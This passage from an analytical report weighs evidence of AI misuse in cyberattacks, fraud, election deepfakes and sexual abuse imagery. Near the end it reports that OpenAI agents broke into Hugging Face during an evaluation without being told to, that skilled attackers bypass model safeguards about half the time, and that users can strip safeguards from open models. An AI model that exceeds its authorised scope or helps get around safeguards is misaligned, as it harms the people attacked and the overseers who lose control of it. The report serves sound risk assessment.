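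The most worrying reports concern attacks after most of these studies stopped collecting data. An August 2026 newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, collected several of them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against industrial computers that run water systems, power generation and chemical plants. CISA named no attacker, but experts told the news site Axios that an Iranian-backed group was reasonably likely to be responsible. They thought the same group had probably broken into a British power plant, which shut down for four days in July.

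More than 100 American water facilities suffered cyberattacks that month. According to the newsletter, AI might make such facilities more attractive targets. Each serves a small area, so attacking one used to cause too little disruption to justify days of skilled work. If AI does most of that work, attacking a hundred at once becomes worthwhile. RUSI's point about a surplus of victims applies less here, because the attackers want disruption and have no ransoms to negotiate.

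The newsletter also cites a Bloomberg report in which Taiwanese researchers said Chinese state hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The hackers mostly used DeepSeek, which is weaker than the best American models but cheaper and less likely to refuse.

If the Taiwanese estimate is right, AI substantially increased the number of attacks, and this did not require the strongest models. But twice as many attacks may not cause twice the damage, particularly if the additional ones are aimed at less valuable targets. In the Iranian case, the shutdown clearly did harm, but AI's role is uncertain because CISA's warning concerned attacks in the United States, and the newsletter gives no direct evidence that AI was used in the British attack.

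### The PHP scare

The discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, tested these fears in October 2026. One flaw's history went back to a 2024 security audit (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP's volunteers and staff had put off repairing it, partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use it to take over a server. In 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif developed working attacks with help from AI (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in identifying the problem (Forlini, 2026, *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*).

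PHP released patches on 21 October. Many people expected criminals to use AI to work out the attack from the patches before website owners could install them, and companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline. OpenAI called the discovery "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Black October*).

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the patches came out, but could not tell whether it would have worked, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) reported active attacks after the release. As of 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. On 30 October, Whittaker wrote that a wave of mass hacks had been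 largely averted.

The observed damage was smaller than feared, but the fear may not have been exaggerated, since it led so many people to repair their servers or switch them off. Quiet break-ins might also have gone undiscovered in the first nine days. In the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time to discovery was 122 days. The episode is better evidence of AI's capability than of the harm it causes. AI helped turn a flaw that experts had left alone for two years into a working attack, and this time the people who did it first wanted the flaw repaired.

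### Elections in 2024 and 2026

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined cases from a WIRED database, after many commentators had predicted that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale in the 2024 elections. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a candidate with laryngitis had used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive cases, the paper estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring an actor or an editor, would often have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

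The database relied on cases that somebody had noticed, so it has the same selection effect that Kapoor and Narayanan criticise in other incident databases. Making a thousand videos at a few hundred dollars each would also be expensive, even though one is cheap. In a broader count, Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during that year's major elections. That figure excludes AI content that the fact-checkers didn't examine or didn't recognise as AI.

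In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier predicted that AI-generated misinformation would have a small effect. They argued that the internet already holds far more false content than anyone reads, and that most of its readers belong to a small group who look for it. Few people would therefore see the extra content that cheaper production makes possible. Better quality would also add little, since a real photograph with a false caption can already mislead people who want to believe it. The influence operations that AI companies have exposed mostly fit this account.

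Critics reply that counting fakes overlooks other harms, such as the loss of trust if politicians can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in *The Liar's Dividend*, a series of experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen a video of it. The experiments therefore give little sign that deepfakes have yet made people doubt video.

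Harassment can affect elections without persuading voters. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, reported more than 35,000 mentions of sexual deepfakes depicting 26 members of Congress, 25 of them women. Counts of misinformation would not include a woman who decided against running for office because of such images.

Chatbots that argue with voters are a more direct challenge to the claim that AI adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. The conversations changed people's opinions, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Simon and colleagues' point about demand still applies, because the participants were paid, while a propagandist would have to find people willing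 to talk.

The use of AI in American political campaigns grew sharply between 2024 and the midterms of November 2026. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), by Nieman Lab, cites a count by the journalism institute Poynter that puts the spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. The ratio is so large partly because the 2024 figure must have been only about $60,000. The money was spent on promoting the ads, which suggests that reaching voters is still expensive even when making an ad is not.

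Most political advertising is lawful, and using AI to make it is not misuse in itself. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), published by Fortune, describes uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it. The spending total includes both unlabelled pictures of things like nonexistent factories, which may mislead nobody about a candidate, and invented speech by real candidates, which can mislead even with a label. The total shows that the rarity of AI content in 2024 was temporary, but it doesn't measure how much deception occurred or how many votes changed.

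## What victim reports and official assessments show

Police forces, charities and government agencies collect victim reports and publish their own assessments. Their most detailed figures cover online fraud and sexual abuse imagery.

### Fraud complaints

The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 complaints in 2025 were related to AI, with losses of $893 million. These complaints made up 2.2% of about a million complaints, and their losses made up 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The shares vary widely by type of crime.

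| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | AI-related losses | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |

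The figures are probably too low for crimes in which victims cannot tell that AI was used. In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks an employee to transfer money. The employee cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote the email. Cloned voices are also hard to detect. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook an AI clone for the real speaker 80% of the time.

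The FBI also says that investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion in total. It treats the gap between that sum and $632 million as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved, but the same gap would exist if most of these frauds involved no AI.

The figures may also be too high. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that contains a reference to AI, including those from victims who wrongly guess that a scammer's photographs were AI-made. The label would also cover someone who paid for a fake trading system advertised as running on AI, even if the fraudster never used any. SecureWorld's *AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the total "a floor, not a ceiling", which is true only if nearly all of these references are correct. Even where fraudsters did use AI, they might have stolen much of the money without it.

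The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, and which makes up 19.5% of AI-related complaints but only 7.2% of all complaints. The difference is therefore weak evidence that AI makes fraud more effective. Within investment fraud, the average loss was $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. For all other complaints, the averages were $14,500 and $13,100. AI may explain these smaller gaps, or fraudsters who use AI may choose richer victims.

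The FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so its AI figures cannot yet show a trend. Total losses go back further, and they grew more slowly after ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. They rose about two and a half times in the two years before, from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and then doubled over three years to $20.9 billion in 2025. Growth might have slowed further without AI, so these totals don't rule out a large contribution from AI, but they are not evidence of one either.

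### Deepfakes and cloned voices

Estimates of deepfake fraud depend heavily on who produces them. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, said in November 2024 that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, but it gave no total. Entrust, a company that sells identity checks, reported one deepfake attempt every five minutes in 2024, or about 105,000 that year.

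These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Entrust counted attempts to get past identity checks, and a blocked attempt may cause no financial loss. The FBI counted people who lost money and mentioned AI when they complained. Entrust also has a commercial interest in a high number, and outsiders cannot check what it classed as a deepfake.

A few large cases can dominate the losses. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. That fraud cost nearly as much as all the AI-related business email compromise Americans reported in 2025. Year-to-year changes in such losses may therefore mean very little.

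### Sexual abuse imagery

The case for growth is much stronger for sexual imagery. A sexual image of a real person made without consent is itself the harm, whereas with phishing, researchers have to estimate how many clicks lead to stolen money.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and has it removed, began monitoring AI-made material in 2023. The table combines figures from several of its publications. The 2024 totals are calculated from the increase the IWF reported for 2025.

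| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI images and videos | about 7,040 | 8,029 | – |
| AI videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| AI still images | about 7,030 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Reports from children who believed an image of them was faked | – | 397 | 420 |

The best-known figure is the 26,385% rise in videos reported in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). It is so large because the IWF found only 13 videos in 2024, when realistic ones had just begun to appear. The total number of images and videos rose by 14%, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the IWF counted the same way in both years, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video once the tools allowed it, or analysts may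 have spent more of their time on videos.

Still images then increased sharply. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (the IWF's earlier totals imply 4,586). Since 2025 was a low year for still images, 2024 is a fairer comparison, and the IWF found nearly as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024.

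AI-generated material remains a small share of confirmed reports of child sexual abuse imagery. The 491 reports in the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) amount to 0.16% of the 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds given in The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The true share is probably higher, since analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim from real photographs. The count also depends on where analysts look.

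Reports from victims don't have that second problem. Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves to a confidential service called Report Remove. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026 from children who thought an image had been faked. The monthly rate more than doubled, although some children were mistaken and some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent.

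AI has also removed the need for skill to make such imagery. According to the IWF, someone with as few as 20 pictures of a child can, in as little as 15 minutes, adapt an image model to depict that child, and single apps now do work that used to require several tools. Modified open models are the most common tools for making this imagery, according to the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025). Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open image models added considerable risk, and the counts since then support that judgment.

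Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, made such images even easier to produce. In late December 2025 and January 2026, users could ask Grok in public replies to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or revealing swimwear as sexualised, and it didn't check whether the original photographs already were. But even if only a tenth of the images were abusive, Grok's users made about three times as many in 11 days as the Telegram bot that Kapoor and colleagues described was known to have produced by 2020.

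The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the clearinghouse to which American companies report child abuse imagery, received about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material while scanning data gathered to train AI models. That material was already in circulation, so the fifteenfold rise cannot be used to measure how many people used AI to make more.

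### Incident databases

Databases of AI incidents also show steep growth. The best known include the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's monthly count of incidents involving AI-generated content has risen significantly since 2021, but Bengio and colleagues, who reproduce it, caution that such databases do not replace systematic measurement.

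Like other such databases, the OECD's monitor counts incidents from news articles. If the number of deepfake frauds stayed the same but newspapers went from reporting one in a hundred to one in fifty, the count would double. The opposite can happen when a crime becomes too common to be news.

Misclassified incidents can also distort counts of malicious use. The OECD's *AI-Driven Surge in Software Vulnerabilities Leads to Cybersecurity Breaches in 2026* (2026), a database entry with an AI-written summary, describes a doubling in the discovery of software flaws, which defenders look for as well as attackers. It also lists "autonomous AI agents" among the hackers who broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those agents were OpenAI's and were taking part in a security evaluation in July 2026. No criminal had told them to attack. The break-in was serious, but it was not misuse,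 and anyone who counts such entries to track criminal hacking will include it by mistake. The OECD warns that the entries don't represent its official views.

### Official warnings

Police and security agencies agree that AI is making crime worse, but they rarely say by how much. Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that AI was increasing the speed, reach and sophistication of criminal operations. According to the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), Europol has also reported a rise in malicious language models that make it easier to become a cybercriminal. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues, however, suggests that few criminals get much use out of these products.

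In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that AI would "almost certainly" make hacking more effective and efficient in the period to 2027, meaning a probability of at least 95%. Such high confidence is easy to justify because the claim is modest, and would be true even if AI only saved hackers an hour a week. The NCSC's judgment that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 was a riskier forecast.

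The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 likewise indicates the direction of change but not its size. CISA's position has become more specific. Before the 2024 election, it said that generative AI would probably not create new risks to election systems but might amplify existing ones. Its 2026 warning reports actual use of AI-generated code in attacks on industrial computers, but does not establish whether the hackers could have written the code themselves.

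Agencies may know more than they can publish, so their agreement deserves some weight. They also have reason to err on the side of warning, because the public blames them for attacks they failed to foresee and seldom for false alarms.

### The International AI Safety Report

The most thorough official assessment is the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI in their operations, but were uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. They also rated AI's contribution to four kinds of activity.

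| Activity | Trend, 2024 to 2025 | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Rising | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Continuing at a high level | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Rising | Limited, probably secondary to other factors |
| Developing new attacks | Rising | Some, but probably secondary to other factors |

"Very likely" describes how confident Bengio and colleagues are that AI contributed at all. They reasoned that AI is clearly capable of phishing and that several sources report that offenders use it. The phrase would apply whether AI caused a rise of 1% or 50%. Phishing attempts can also increase without more of them succeeding. In Mandiant's investigations, email phishing accounted for a smaller share of break-ins in 2025 than in 2024.

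The rating for influence operations calls for similar caution because Bengio and colleagues, in their chapter on manipulation, find little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human propaganda. AI may well have increased the amount of propaganda without persuading many more people.

The table also draws mostly on publications by AI companies, which the series marks with an asterisk. They account for 11 of the 14 sources it quotes, and some are threat reports of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. The experts have weighed this evidence carefully, but their agreement with the companies adds no independent observations.

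### What has changed since February

Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025, and their statements about autonomy have quickly become dated. They wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks, because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The First Key Update of October 2025 had made a similar judgment and named hackers working with AI as the main near-term threat.

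The claim about long attacks no longer holds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

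The statement that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete real-world cyberattack is also out of date, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to. But the broader finding that humans stay involved has held up better for misuse. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, AI agents sometimes did nearly all the work, but people still set the goals.

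In the December tests, researchers measured the models' capability on a simulated network, and nobody was harmed. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A criminal using the models to attack a real company would have to get past the safeguards and then avoid the company's security staff.

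Safeguards do not reliably prevent misuse. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers with ten attempts could bypass them about half the time. They also found that open models, whose safeguards users can remove, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, offenders will be able to run a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra on their own machines before the end of 2027.
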